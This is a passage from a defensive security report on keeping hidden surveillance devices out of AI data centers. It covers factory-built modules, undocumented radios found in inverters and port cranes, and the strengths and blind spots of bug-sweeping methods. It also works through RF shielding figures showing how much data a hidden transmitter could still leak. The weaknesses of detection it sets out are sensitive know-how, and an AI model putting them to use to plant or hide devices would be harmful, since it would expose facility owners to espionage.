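Under the ODNI checklist, inspectors may accept common metal goods after looking at them, but specially fabricated items count as inspectable only if a construction surveillance technician was present when the factory made them. Inspectors can check plumbing and mechanical parts only if no tape, insulation or other finish covers them. Concrete parts cast off site, like those in the Moscow embassy, are unacceptable unless a technician inspects them during casting or a US factory makes them and ships them securely.

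Another weakness of custom orders is that the factory may know exactly where they are going. An order for a custom switchboard includes drawings and a delivery address, whereas a buyer can choose an ordinary door from a shop without saying what it is for.

Data-center developers increasingly buy large sections of a facility as factory-built modules. A module might be a power unit with switchgear and batteries already inside, a cooling unit with its pumps and controls, or a section of a data hall with power and cooling connections in place. Factory crews can build modules while site crews are still pouring foundations, which saves time and reduces the number of electricians needed on site. But a module may arrive with its walls closed and its cables hidden, and it may contain parts from dozens of suppliers.

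The Tech Spec applies the same security standards to prefabricated SCIFs wherever the factory is. An AI company following this approach would start surveillance at the factory. This could be easier than watching a campus with thousands of workers, since a module factory has fewer people and repeats the same work indoors. Buyers of large electrical equipment often send engineers to watch a final test. They could also send a trained observer earlier, while the panels are open, to photograph the wiring and compare the parts with the approved list.

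Buying identical modules also lets the owner assign them at random. If the owner orders 40 identical power modules and draws lots after delivery to decide which one will feed the encryption room, someone who has altered one module has a one-in-40 chance of reaching that room. Drawing lots doesn't help against an attacker who only needs to reach some part of the data halls, or who has altered all 40 modules.

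The owner could also open four of the 40 modules completely. That would have only a 10 percent chance of finding a single altered module, but it would reveal a change the factory had made to every module, if the inspectors recognized it. They would need to compare the modules with an independently approved design as well as with each other.

A part bought from an American supplier may have been made abroad. ODNI's checklist says that goods nobody can inspect must be "procured in the US and securely shipped," but that doesn't require them to be made there. An American distributor may sell a battery cabinet with imported cells and a controller from a third country. Sealed transport protects the cabinet only after it leaves the distributor's warehouse.

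### Equipment that communicates by design

Much of the equipment in a data center is supposed to send data. Manufacturers use remote connections to diagnose faults and update software, and operators use them to run a large site with a small staff.

| Equipment | Why it communicates | What an intruder with access might do |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers and switchgear | Reports load, temperature and faults | Follow the site's power use; trip breakers if remote control is available |
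| Inverters and batteries | Sends performance data; receives updates | Change settings or disable backup power |
| Cooling controllers | Allows remote diagnosis and tuning | Let the halls overheat |
| Building management systems | Brings readings and controls together | Learn how the site works; reach connected systems |
| Cameras and door systems | Allows remote viewing and access changes | Watch guards; open doors |

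An inverter converts direct current from a battery or solar panel into the alternating current that most equipment uses. Many backup power systems in data centers contain one, so a warning about solar inverters is relevant even to a site with no solar panels, although a backup power system may not have the same parts or faults as a solar inverter.

A cellular radio inside this equipment would bypass the owner's network and firewalls. It would be more useful for sabotaging the equipment than for collecting conversations or model weights.

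### The 2025 reports on inverters and batteries

On 14 May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts who take apart grid-connected equipment to look for security problems had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters. One of the two anonymous sources in the story, which TechCentral republished, said that undocumented devices, including cellular radios, had also turned up in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months.

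The sources warned that someone could use the devices to get around firewalls, with potentially catastrophic results. They would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices had been found. Reuters couldn't find out how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined. That number matters because three radios in five units would suggest a common practice, while three in 5,000 might be a few unusual product versions.

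The US government had not publicly acknowledged the discoveries. A spokesman for the energy department told Reuters that manufacturers often fail to disclose and document what their products can do, and that such functions "may not have malicious intent." The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to what it called the smearing of China's infrastructure achievements. Huawei, the world's largest inverter supplier, declined to comment. It had left the US inverter market in 2019, so one can infer little from its silence about the devices found there.

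The trade publication pv magazine said in *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* (2025) that it could not verify the account. In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025), security expert Bruce Schneier called the Reuters article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for more details and credible named sources. His criticism was fair at the time, because nobody outside the investigation could check even the model numbers.

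Stronger evidence came in September 2025, when Reuters reported on an advisory from the US Federal Highway Administration. The agency warned that undocumented cellular radios had been found in certain foreign-made inverters and battery management systems, and said such equipment powers roadside cameras, weather stations and vehicle chargers. It told operators to list their inverters, scan for unexpected radio signals, and disable or remove any undocumented radios.

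The advisory makes it much more likely that the radios exist, because a government agency told people to look for them. But it did not name the manufacturers or their countries, and it may have drawn on the same discoveries as the May story. It did not establish that anyone had used the radios to spy.

DW reports no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid. However, an ordinary maintenance connection can be enough to switch off individual units. In its May story, Reuters reported that someone in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, which led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. An owner who worries only about hidden radios could therefore overlook a remote connection described in the manual.

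### The modems on port cranes

Congress had already investigated a similar problem at American ports. ZPMC, a Chinese state-owned company, built about 80 percent of the large cranes that move containers between ships and docks there. In March 2024 two House committees disclosed that investigators had found cellular modems on some of its cranes. According to the committees, the cranes didn't need the modems to operate, and the ports' contracts with ZPMC didn't include them. The Wall Street Journal reported that investigators found more than a dozen modems on cranes at one port and another modem in a server room at a different port.

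The committees published a longer report that September, warning that the modems could bypass firewalls and potentially disrupt ports. They were also concerned about control equipment from Western companies such as ABB, because ZPMC's workers installed it on the cranes in China. A data-center owner faces the same problem if a trusted company makes a controller but someone else builds it into a cooling module.

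ZPMC replied that its cranes posed no cybersecurity risk to any port, and that reports made without a proper review of the facts could mislead the public. The American Association of Port Authorities said it knew of no security breach caused by the cranes. Both had an interest in defending the cranes, since ZPMC wanted more orders and the ports could not easily replace equipment they used every day. Still, the committees did not publish evidence that anyone had used the modems to spy or to interfere with a port.

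In February 2024, the Coast Guard ordered ports to take extra cybersecurity measures for Chinese-made cranes, and it added more that November. It explained publicly that the cranes are designed to be controlled, serviced and programmed remotely. That reasoning holds even if every modem on the cranes was installed only for maintenance.

### An undocumented part is not proof of spying

A manufacturer may put the same circuit board with a built-in radio in several models and leave the radio unused in some. A subcontractor may substitute a part during a shortage, or a service department may add a modem without telling whoever writes the manual. All of these are poor practice, and any of them could leave an owner with a radio that isn't on the parts list.

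Investigators would learn more about a radio found in building equipment by checking whether it has power and an active SIM card, where it sends data, and which commands it accepts. Regular temperature readings sent to a service center would suggest maintenance. A radio that sent nothing until it received a secret command would be much harder to explain innocently, as would a modem hidden inside a part labeled as something else. Even if investigators proved that a device had a secret function, a criminal or rogue employee might have added it, so linking it to a government would take further evidence.

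An owner can act without settling any of this. If nobody can explain why a battery cabinet contains a cellular modem, the owner can refuse delivery or have the manufacturer remove the modem. Publicly accusing the manufacturer of espionage or imposing a government ban on all of its products requires far better evidence.

The energy department told Reuters that it was trying to close gaps in disclosure, partly through software bills of materials, which list a program's components. Such a list may reveal suspicious software but could easily miss an extra radio. Owners also need a list of the physical parts, with every radio, antenna and network port marked, and someone has to compare that list with a real unit.

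### Restrictions on what owners may buy

US restrictions are much tighter for some products and buyers than for others, and video cameras face some of the clearest limits. Section 889 of a 2018 defense law bars federal agencies from buying certain equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. It also generally bars agencies from contracting with companies that use such equipment as an important part of their own systems, even for unrelated work. An AI company with federal contracts therefore has to check its cameras, though it is less clear how far the rule applies to its landlord's cameras.

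The Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment for sale, has also stopped approving new products from several of these companies. In October 2025 it voted to extend the ban to new devices containing certain radio modules made by them. The rule could keep some risky parts out of other companies' products, but it wouldn't detect a radio that the manufacturer failed to declare.

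Newer restrictions on batteries apply mainly to government buyers. From October 2027, the Defense Department may not buy batteries from six Chinese companies, including CATL and BYD. A Senate bill introduced in February 2025 would apply a similar ban to the Department of Homeland Security, according to a Reuters story on TechCentral. Owners of private data centers can also have a financial reason to avoid Chinese suppliers, because a 2025 tax law denies credits to new battery and solar projects that depend too heavily on them.

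In 2019 federal officials diverted a large Chinese-made transformer bound for a government power agency in Colorado to Sandia National Laboratories, according to the Wall Street Journal. The government has not published what the laboratory found. In May 2020 President Trump declared an emergency over foreign equipment in the power grid, and that December the energy department banned some utilities from buying certain Chinese equipment. President Biden suspended Trump's order in January 2021, and the department withdrew its ban three months later.

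States have their own rules. A 2021 Texas law bars businesses from making agreements that give companies tied to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia access to or control over critical infrastructure, including the power grid. But it exempts access that the business specifically allows for warranty and product support. Support connections are attractive to intruders, so a site can comply with the law and still be vulnerable.

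None of these rules is a general ban on private developers buying Chinese-made power or cooling equipment. Such a ban would be hard to follow because China makes so much of this equipment. DW cites figures from Loom, an organization that studies the issue, showing that China supplies 88 percent of the lithium-ion batteries imported into Europe. A ban based on the country of final assembly would also miss foreign parts inside American products, and it might exclude a well-documented Chinese product in favor of a poorly documented one from elsewhere.

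Developers therefore have to set most of the terms themselves. A purchase contract could require the manufacturer to disclose every way the equipment can communicate, leave out radios the site doesn't need, and get approval before substituting parts. The owner could also buy one extra unit of each important model. After delivery, the owner could choose one of the units and pay an independent laboratory to take it apart. For a battery controller, this would cost very little compared with the campus. For a transformer the size of a house, the owner would probably have to settle for sending an observer to the factory and closely examining the transformer's monitoring electronics.

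## Inspecting a new building for hidden devices

An owner who has vetted the crews and checked the deliveries may still want specialists in technical surveillance countermeasures (TSCM) to search the building. Their instruments detect hidden devices only indirectly. An X-ray image shows dense parts, a harmonic detector responds to semiconductors, a radio receiver picks up transmissions, and a thermal camera shows heat. A hidden device may not produce one or more of these signs, so a good team uses several methods.

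The Department of Energy's *Technical Surveillance Countermeasures* (2024), which sets rules for the department's headquarters, distinguishes surveys from inspections. A survey is a full technical, physical and visual examination of an area, while an inspection covers a narrower concern, such as a gift, a new piece of furniture or a finished renovation. The owner of a new AI facility would want a survey of the empty building, then inspections of whatever arrives later.

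### Searching by eye

Searchers check each room against the approved drawings, account for every socket, sensor, duct and cable, and open whatever doesn't match. This can find devices that are switched off or have no battery, as well as preparations that no instrument would detect, such as a spare conduit or an unexplained cavity.

A visual search fails when a device is inside a solid part or looks like ordinary equipment. In *Evaluating the practical range of harmonic radar to detect smart electronics*, Perez, Arguello and colleagues show a commercial smart lock that looks just like an ordinary one, and warn that searching for such devices by eye is slow and error-prone. Searchers also need accurate drawings, so changes the builders didn't record slow them down.

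### X-rays

X-rays pass easily through plastic, wood and wallboard, but metal and other dense materials absorb more of them. An inspector puts a source on one side of an object and a detector on the other, and gets a shadow picture of what is inside. Batteries, coils and circuit boards usually stand out.

The picture is most useful when the inspector can compare it with one of an identical object that they trust. The NSA's technicians made this kind of comparison when they examined the typewriters from Moscow. Without a reference, an inspector looking at a modern conference phone can't easily tell which of its dozens of chips belong there. A reference from the same factory doesn't help if someone altered the whole batch.

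Concrete is much harder to X-ray than furniture or thin partition walls. If every 2.5 centimeters stopped half the beam, a 20-centimeter slab would let through one part in 256, and a 50-centimeter column about one part in a million. The inspector also needs access to both sides and has to keep people clear of the radiation. X-rays are therefore better suited to furniture, phones, card readers and thin partition walls than to the frame of a building.

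### Finding semiconductors by their harmonics

A non-linear junction detector sends out a radio wave at one frequency and checks for a response at two or three times that frequency. The junctions inside diodes and transistors pass current more easily in one direction than the other, which distorts the wave and adds multiples of the original frequency, called harmonics. Perez and colleagues, for example, transmitted at 2.328 GHz and set their receiver to 4.656 GHz. Wallboard, wood and most other building materials return only the original frequency, so a harmonic suggests electronics. The method works even if the hidden device has no battery.

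Its weakness is range. The outgoing wave spreads out, so the power reaching a device at distance R falls with R². The device's second harmonic grows with the square of the power that reaches it, so it falls with R⁴, and it loses another factor of R² on the way back:

received power ∝ (transmitted power)² / R⁶

Doubling the distance therefore leaves 1/64 of the signal, compared with 1/16 for an ordinary radar echo. A searcher would need eight times the transmitter power to make up for the loss. That may not work, because Perez and colleagues found that more power also makes the amplifiers unstable and raises the radar's own noise.

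Tech Briefs' *Remote Detection of Electronic Devices* gives a maximum range of about 2 meters for finding eavesdropping devices, and a more typical range of 15 to 30 centimeters. Published experiments broadly agree. Perez and colleagues tested six small gadgets in a chamber that blocks outside signals and absorbs echoes:

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| All six gadgets | Detected every time at up to 5 centimeters |
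| Bluetooth pedometer | Detected 82 percent of the time on average, at up to 60 centimeters |
| One of two smart plugs | Detected 67 percent of the time on average, at up to 60 centimeters |
| Thermometer | Detected only at short range |
| Laptop, with a different antenna setup | Detected at 2 meters, the longest distance the chamber allowed |
| Cork and empty can | False alarms about 5 percent of the time |

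Making the software more sensitive let the researchers detect the gadgets from farther away but also produced more false alarms. They did not test any behind a wall, so these figures are a poor guide to detecting a device in concrete, where the concrete and steel would weaken the signal.

The angle between a device and the detector also affects whether a search finds it. In *Harmonic response vs. target orientation*, Mazzaro, Gallagher and colleagues (2022) rotated devices in front of a radar a little over 2 meters away. They could barely detect one smart light bulb and couldn't detect another at all. One handheld radio returned a signal about 10,000 times stronger than the background on average, but the signal's strength varied greatly as the radio turned. Most of that signal came through the radio's antenna. A searcher who scans a wall from only one angle could miss a device that a scan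 from another angle would reveal.

Buildings also contain many natural junctions. Where two different metals touch, or metal meets its own rust, the contact can distort a radio wave much as a diode does. The patent *Non-linear junction detector* lists nails, screws and bolts as common sources. Modern detectors compare the second and third harmonics, because the second is usually stronger when the signal comes from electronics. According to Crypto Museum, a website about the history of secret communications, this comparison distinguishes a circuit from a rusty nail "with reasonable certainty." It would not distinguish a bug from the loose diodes that Soviet workers reportedly threw into the concrete in Moscow, because diodes are semiconductor devices too.

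The detector can also cause its own false alarms. Microwaves & RF's *Harmonic Radars Search for Hidden Devices* reports that harmonics can leak from the instrument. Perez and colleagues saw this happen when they replaced a digital thermometer with a cardboard box of the same size and still got a response, though a weaker one.

Building inspectors still have to work close to the wall, but engineers are trying to extend the range of harmonic radar. Hackaday's *Harmonic Radar Finds Hidden Electronics* (2026) describes a system of many small antennas working together (a phased array) that can locate electronics from a distance. It is meant to let people stay away from electronics that may be attached to something dangerous.

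### Radio signals

A spectrum analyzer shows how strong radio signals are at each frequency. The team records the signals in a room, compares them with a recording from outside, and tries to explain any signal that is stronger indoors. A directional antenna can then help them find the source.

This method covers much more space than harmonic detection. *Radar^2* (2022) tested a way to detect a small radar that someone might use to spy on people in a room. It detected the radar every time at up to 20 meters and 85 percent of the time at 25 meters, even with people walking around. These results are close to a best case, because the radar was switched on and the researchers knew what kind of signal to look for.

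*To See or Not to See* (2025), a survey of ways to identify electronic devices, notes that radio detection can find a hidden device only if it transmits. Perez and colleagues list equipment that the usual wireless scanners miss: recorders that save to a memory card, wired microphones, and transmitters that send short bursts or spread their signals over many frequencies. A Wi-Fi scanner will also miss a Bluetooth device, even though both use the same radio band.

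Short bursts are hard to detect because most receivers step through the frequencies and cover only part of the spectrum at any moment. If a device sends one very short burst an hour and the receiver covers the right band 5 percent of the time, an eight-hour inspection has a 34 percent chance of catching at least one burst. A receiver that records a wide band continuously is more likely to capture a burst, but someone still has to distinguish it from the signals of phones and passing cars.

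An eavesdropper who knows about an inspection may switch the device off. The Department of Energy therefore forbids staff to discuss an inspection in the area where it will take place. During the inspection, staff must keep their computers running, stay at their desks and write down any questions for the technician. The department warns that switching a device off makes it "infinitely more difficult to detect." That warning is fair for a radio search but too strong as a general rule, because an X-ray or harmonic detector can still find a device without power.

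### Heat

Electronics turn nearly all the power they use into heat, so a thermal camera can show a warm patch on the surface in front of them. Suppose a wall loses about 10 watts per square meter for each degree Celsius it is warmer than the room. A device giving off one watt through a patch 10 centimeters square would warm that patch by about 10 degrees, which is easy to see. A device giving off a hundredth of a watt would warm it by only a tenth of a degree. A good camera might detect that, but a hot-water pipe or an hour of sun on the other side of the wall could cause the same warming.

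Thermal imaging misses devices that are switched off, use very little power or are deep inside concrete, where the heat spreads out before it reaches the surface. It works best in an empty building at a steady temperature, with the heating, lights and known equipment off for several hours. The circuits inside the walls must stay live, or a device that runs on mains power will cool down along with everything else.

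### Cables and mains wiring

Technicians can test a cable by sending an electrical pulse along it and timing any echoes, a method called reflectometry. Part of the pulse reflects wherever the cable's electrical properties change, such as at a joint, a damaged section or an added connection. Signals in many cables travel about 20 centimeters per nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so an echo after 100 nanoseconds indicates a change about 10 meters away.

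An echo shows where something is on the cable but doesn't identify it. The patent *Surveillance device detection utilizing non linear junction detection and reflectometry* adds harmonic testing. The technician sends a single frequency down the cable and compares the second and third harmonics that return, which helps to tell a semiconductor from a corroded joint. Research Electronics International's *Line tracing method and apparatus utilizing non-linear junction detecting locator probe* describes a handheld probe that follows a line and locates the junctions on it. Someone still has to examine each suspected semiconductor by hand. Neither patent shows how often its method succeeds.

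Cable tests can miss a device that picks up signals without touching the conductor, or one inside the equipment at the end of the cable. They are most useful when the installer tested every cable on the day it went in, because later results can be compared with the original ones. Owners often pay for these initial tests anyway to find faulty cables, so they should keep the results.

Mains wiring can power a bug and carry its signals out of the room. A technician can look for these signals by connecting a receiver to the wiring through a filter that blocks the supply frequency. Chargers, LED lights and motor drives put electrical noise on the same wires, so the search is easier before they are installed.

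The technician can also disconnect every known load and measure how much power the circuit still uses. A device that uses a tenth of a watt draws a little under a milliampere at 120 volts, which a sensitive meter can detect on a quiet circuit. If the same circuit were feeding a 100-kilowatt rack, the device would account for about a millionth of the power.

### Permanent monitoring

An owner can install receivers that record radio signals continuously and raise an alarm when a new one appears. In the earlier example of one burst an hour, a receiver that covered the right band 5 percent of the time would catch about 36 bursts in a month. Of these methods, only continuous monitoring can detect a device that someone brings in after the inspection.

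Radio monitoring misses equipment that never transmits. It also depends on knowing which signals are normal for the building, so if a bug is already transmitting when monitoring starts, the system may treat its signal as normal. An owner should therefore start recording while the building is empty and keep those recordings. The receivers also need securing, because they are networked electronics that a contractor installs in the most sensitive rooms.

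Running the system takes people as well as equipment. The Defense Department's Instruction 5240.05, its 2014 policy on TSCM, lets commanders of sensitive facilities install monitoring equipment if they consult a lawyer and the TSCM program manager, use trained operators, and pay for the system over its whole life. They must also plan how to respond to an alert. An AI company that buys receivers also needs staff who can investigate an alarm at any hour, or the equipment will mostly produce recordings that nobody acts on.

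### Before the walls close and the racks arrive

The best time to inspect differs from one method to another, because some need the device to be running and others need everything else to be absent:

| Stage | Most useful methods | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Walls and floors open | Search by eye against drawings; photographs; X-rays of suspect parts | Inspectors can see into cavities and reach both sides |
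| Walls closed, few fittings installed | Harmonic detection | Little other electronic equipment is nearby |
| Power on, rooms still empty | Radio, thermal and mains tests | A device wired to the mains now has power, and there is little noise to mask it |
| Furniture and racks arriving | X-rays and dismantling of samples, in a separate room | Inspectors can examine each item away from the others |
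| Building in use | Permanent monitoring; inspections after repairs | People and equipment keep arriving |

Racks make a data hall very hard to inspect because they fill it with legitimate electronics. Perez and colleagues expected a laptop to be detectable from farther away than small gadgets because it contains more semiconductors. By the same logic, a rack would return a far stronger signal than a small device in the wall behind it. The servers also produce radio noise, and their fans blow hot air across any surface a thermal camera might examine.

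The time available for harmonic detection may be short even in an ordinary office. Smoke detectors, light fittings, thermostats and door readers all contain semiconductors, and electricians often install them soon after the walls close. A project manager who wants the inspection has to schedule a few days for it between the wall crew's work and the electricians' final fittings.

If a room is inspected early, someone can plant a device afterwards. Once the room has passed inspection, the owner can lock and alarm it and have a construction surveillance technician accompany anyone who goes back in. The Department of Energy offers advice on technical surveillance countermeasures (TSCM) before and during construction, partly to avoid expensive changes later. It also requires inspections of completed construction, furnishings and electronic equipment that its TSCM team has not examined.

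### What a clean result proves

A clean result lowers the probability that a building contains a device by an amount that depends on how likely a device was beforehand and how likely the inspection was to find it. For example, if 50 of 1,000 buildings have a device and inspections find 70 percent of devices, they would find 35. The other 15 buildings would pass along with the 950 clean ones, so about 1.6 percent of the buildings that pass (15 of 965) would still have a device.

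The same calculation gives very different answers for other starting points:

| Chance of a device before inspection | After a clean result, if the team finds 30% of devices | 70% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 41% | 23% | 5% |
| 95% | 93% | 85% | 49% |

The bottom row resembles the case of the Moscow embassy, where the Americans had good reason to expect devices. A search that found nothing could not have made that building trustworthy, even if a very good team had done it. An AI company that controlled its site well during construction starts near the top of the table, so those controls may contribute more to its final confidence than the inspection does.

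An inspection is less likely to find every device when a building contains many. If there are ten, and the team has a 70 percent chance of finding each one independently, it will find all ten only about 3 percent of the time and will miss three on average. But it is almost certain to find at least one, so an inspection is much better at revealing that someone has bugged a building heavily than at removing every device.

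Ten devices of the same design probably share the same weak points, so the team might find nearly all of them or none, whereas these examples assume that each detection is independent. The examples also assume that the team correctly explains every alarm. If a technician wrongly attributes a strange reading to a rusty screw, the team will still report that the room is clean.

All of these inputs are illustrative, and owners can seldom measure them. Nobody knows what share of AI facilities contain a device. Detection rates measured in a laboratory on gadgets in plain view can't simply be applied to devices inside a finished wall. An owner could roughly estimate the detection rate by having a trusted person hide harmless test devices in a few rooms before the inspection team arrives. If the team found 14 out of 20, the measured rate would be 70 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be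 anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent. Test devices that an owner can buy are also likely to be easier to find than ones that an intelligence service has designed to escape inspection.

### Scale, false alarms and repeat inspections

The detector that Perez and colleagues built found every gadget only at very short range, so an inspector using a similar one might check the floor in 10-centimeter squares. A data hall measuring 100 by 50 meters has 500,000 such squares, and at one second each, scanning the floor alone would take 139 hours. A 5 percent false alarm rate would produce 25,000 alarms, and spending ten minutes on each would add more than 4,000 hours. A detector that worked in 30-centimeter squares would cut the scanning to about 15 hours.

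Repeating each measurement would remove many of the random false alarms, but a corroded bolt triggers an alarm every time. Somebody has to look at it, compare it with the drawings or open the floor. After checking a hundred bolts, even a careful technician will be inclined to assume that the next alarm is another bolt.

Cables present a similar problem. Testing all the cables on a campus with 200,000 of them would take more than 16,000 hours at five minutes each, or about eight years of work for one person.

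Owners of large sites will therefore inspect only a sample, which gives much less assurance. If one of a campus's 200 similar rooms contains a device and a team inspects 20 at random, it has a 7 percent chance of finding the device, again assuming that it finds 70 percent of the devices in the rooms it enters. If the owner initially thought there was a 5 percent chance that such a device was present, finding nothing would lower that only to about 4.7 percent. If ten rooms each contain a device, the chance of finding at least one rises to a little over 50 percent. It usually makes more sense to inspect the few most valuable rooms fully and add some others at random.

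A second inspection helps most if it could find devices the first could not. In the 5 percent example, a second clean result would lower the chance of a hidden device from 1.6 percent to about 0.5 percent if the two inspections were independent. But if the first inspection could miss only devices that its equipment can't detect, repeating it with the same equipment would leave the chance at 1.6 percent. The owner would do better to hire a different team, use another method, or open a few walls.

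Confidence in an inspection also fades as people keep entering the building. If repairs and deliveries add a 1 percent chance of a new device every year, the chance that the building contains one rises from 1.6 percent to more than 6 percent after five years, which is higher than before the inspection. This is a reason to inspect after a renovation or an unexplained break-in as well as on fixed dates. Staff can also help spot new devices. The Department of Energy calls the people who work in an area ideal reporters because they notice small changes in a room they see every day.

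Another reason to vary the inspections is that a device might stay dormant until it receives a radio command, reaches a set date or detects voices. A radio search of an empty building would miss a voice-activated transmitter, so the team should also search while people hold a normal but harmless conversation. Searchers found the Great Seal bug at Spaso House in much the same way, while Kennan pretended to dictate.

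### US government policy

The Director of National Intelligence's *Technical Surveillance Countermeasures* (2008), known as ICD 702, requires US intelligence agencies to run TSCM programs for their facilities. The directive also applies to associated contractors, and it describes TSCM as combining counterintelligence and security. Agencies must assign their inspectors according to risk, and a national committee coordinates training, research and the exchange of technical information. The Federation of American Scientists' public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still shows ICD 702 under its original 2008 date.

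Under the Defense Department's instruction, only organizations with specific approval may do the work or own the equipment. A fully qualified practitioner needs a top secret clearance with access to the most closely held intelligence, a basic course, and at least 40 hours of further training every year. Technicians with a secret clearance can help under a practitioner's supervision.

Even sensitive military facilities do not automatically get repeat inspections. Program managers should first consider whether a facility is a probable and feasible target. The military evidently has to ration its specialists, and an AI company with dozens of offices would have to do the same.

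If someone finds a suspected device, the instruction says to:

1. Secure the area so that nobody can remove the device.
2. Keep working normally, so that the eavesdropper doesn't learn of the discovery.
3. Report it over a secure line from outside the area.
4. Leave the device alone unless it is physically dangerous.
5. Keep a list of everyone who knows.

Officials then decide whether to exploit the device, which could mean studying it or feeding the eavesdropper false information. A private company could follow the same five steps while waiting for help from the authorities. The second step would probably be the hardest for its executives, who would have to keep meeting in a room they knew was bugged.

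The instruction contains no detection rates. It requires the Defense Intelligence Agency to count the reports inspectors write and the devices and hazards they find each year, but those figures would not include the devices inspectors missed. The department's manual for this work, *The Conduct of Technical Surveillance Countermeasures (TSCM)* (2015), is not public. Secrecy makes it harder for an intruder to prepare for an inspection, but it leaves private owners without an official benchmark for judging the firms they hire.

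None of these policies requires an ordinary AI company to inspect anything. *Policy on Technical Surveillance Countermeasures* (2018) removed the Defense Department's TSCM rules from the published federal regulations because they concerned only the department's internal procedures. The department's instruction on TSCM still applies internally.

### What AI developers say

In the October 2024 version of its safety policy, Anthropic said it would begin sweeping its physical offices for hidden devices using "advanced detection equipment and techniques," according to NBC Miami. Anthropic called its published plans for the next tier of safeguards "non-binding descriptions." The news report does not mention data centers or building sites.

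OpenAI's *Corporate Security Senior Manager*, an undated job advertisement on a recruitment site, sought someone to "build and lead" a technical surveillance countermeasures (TSCM) program, which suggests that the program was new or still small. The team's duties covered staff, company events, travel and the homes of prominent employees. The advertisement shows that OpenAI took the threat seriously enough to budget for a specialist, but it doesn't show that anyone had inspected a particular building.

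Other developers may inspect their buildings without announcing it. They have good reason to, since an eavesdropper who knows the schedule can switch a device off. Without revealing its methods or dates, a company could still disclose useful facts afterwards, such as whether specialists examined a new data hall before the racks arrived and whether they had access to the open walls.

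## Shielding and isolation against devices that are missed

If an inspection misses a device, the owner can still try to stop it from sending anything out. A shielded room greatly weakens the signal of a transmitter inside it, though the transmitter may have plenty to collect. A transmitter in the concrete outside the room can send freely but has little to collect. Shielding a building's outer walls therefore encloses any devices in the structure with the staff and machines, while a shielded room inside the building leaves most of those devices outside. Shielding does not protect against a recorder that someone later carries out by hand.

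### Decibels and a worked example

Engineers measure shielding in decibels (dB) and signal power in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt. Every 10 dB of shielding cuts a signal's power to a tenth, so 20 dB leaves a hundredth and 100 dB leaves one part in ten billion.

Suppose a hidden transmitter sends a 2.4 GHz signal at 100 milliwatts, about as much power as a Wi-Fi router. It is behind 100 dB of shielding, and the receiver is 100 meters away.

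1. The transmitter's 100 milliwatts equal 20 dBm.
2. The shield removes 100 dB, leaving -80 dBm.
3. Spreading out over 100 meters of open air costs another 80 dB, leaving about -160 dBm, or 10⁻¹⁹ watts.

The receiver also picks up thermal noise, which at room temperature is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ watts for each hertz of bandwidth. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which anyone could send data through that noise:

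C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the rate in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the AI safety research organization MIRI, notes that for very weak signals the limit depends only on the ratio of signal power to noise power per hertz. The limit is then about 1.44 times that ratio. In this example the ratio is 25, so the limit is about 36 bits per second.

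A terabyte of weights would take about 7,000 years to transmit at that rate, but a 256-bit encryption key would take about seven seconds. Even excellent shielding may not stop a device from leaking a key it has already obtained.

Most of the assumptions favor the eavesdropper: a perfect receiver, ideal coding, unlimited bandwidth, a clear line of sight and no interference from other equipment. The assumption that the antennas work equally well in all directions favors the defender, because a dish about 1.6 meters across would collect roughly 1,000 times as much power.

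| Shielding | Receiver | Power received | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dB | Plain antenna at 100 m | -160 dBm | 36 bit/s |
| 100 dB | Plain antenna at 10 m | -140 dBm | 3,600 bit/s |
| 100 dB | 1.6 m dish at 100 m | -130 dBm | 36,000 bit/s |
| 60 dB | Plain antenna at 100 m | -120 dBm | 360,000 bit/s |
| 60 dB | 1.6 m dish at 100 m | -90 dBm | 75 million bit/s, in a 20 MHz channel |

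With the dish, 100 dB of shielding no longer rules out transmitting live speech, which needs about 16,000 bits per second. With the dish and only 60 dB of shielding, a hidden device could transmit the terabyte in about 30 hours. Guards therefore make the shielding more effective by keeping strangers and unexplained antennas away from the building.

An owner could also mask hidden signals with radio noise. MIRI proposes transmitting random noise inside a metal enclosure, where it would escape through the same gaps as a hidden signal. To limit that signal to 1,000 bits per second across a gigahertz of bandwidth, it would have to be about 62 dB weaker than the noise. US law generally bars private companies from jamming radio signals, so an owner would need legal advice first, even though the enclosure would contain most of the noise.

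### Where shields leak

Solid metal blocks radio waves far better than necessary. By MIRI's figures, a millimeter of mild steel would weaken an 800 MHz signal by more than 1,200 dB. The weak points are breaks in the metal. A slot's length usually matters more than its width, and at 10 GHz, where the wavelength is 3 centimeters, a gap 1.5 centimeters long in a door seal can leak badly.

Doors are probably the weakest point. A shielded door has to touch its frame all the way round, usually through springy metal strips that bend, collect dirt and wear out. Unified Facilities Guide Specifications' *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011), a template for US military building contracts, includes tests of how doors bear a load, sag and close. An open door defeats the shield. Two shielded doors with a small lobby between them solve this if interlocks keep at least one closed at all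 times. Thiergart and colleagues already call for interlocking doors at every entrance to protected areas, to stop people from following someone in, and those same doors could be shielded.

A shielded room also needs ventilation, so builders cover its air openings with honeycomb panels made of many narrow metal tubes. Each tube blocks radio waves that are too long to fit through it. A tube 1 centimeter wide and 4 centimeters long weakens a 10 GHz signal by about 100 dB. A copper wire pushed through a tube would carry signals out, so copper cables need filters, but an optical fiber with no metal in its jacket can pass through a tube.

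The NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994) requires tests around the whole door frame, at the air ducts, filters and accessible joints, and on at least every 180 square feet (17 square meters) of surface. The lowest result becomes the rating for the whole enclosure, which is sensible because an eavesdropper will use the worst leak. The enclosure must keep its performance for at least five years without anyone retightening its bolts. A data center may run much longer, so the owner should budget for repeat tests, and for a new test whenever someone adds a cable or pipe.

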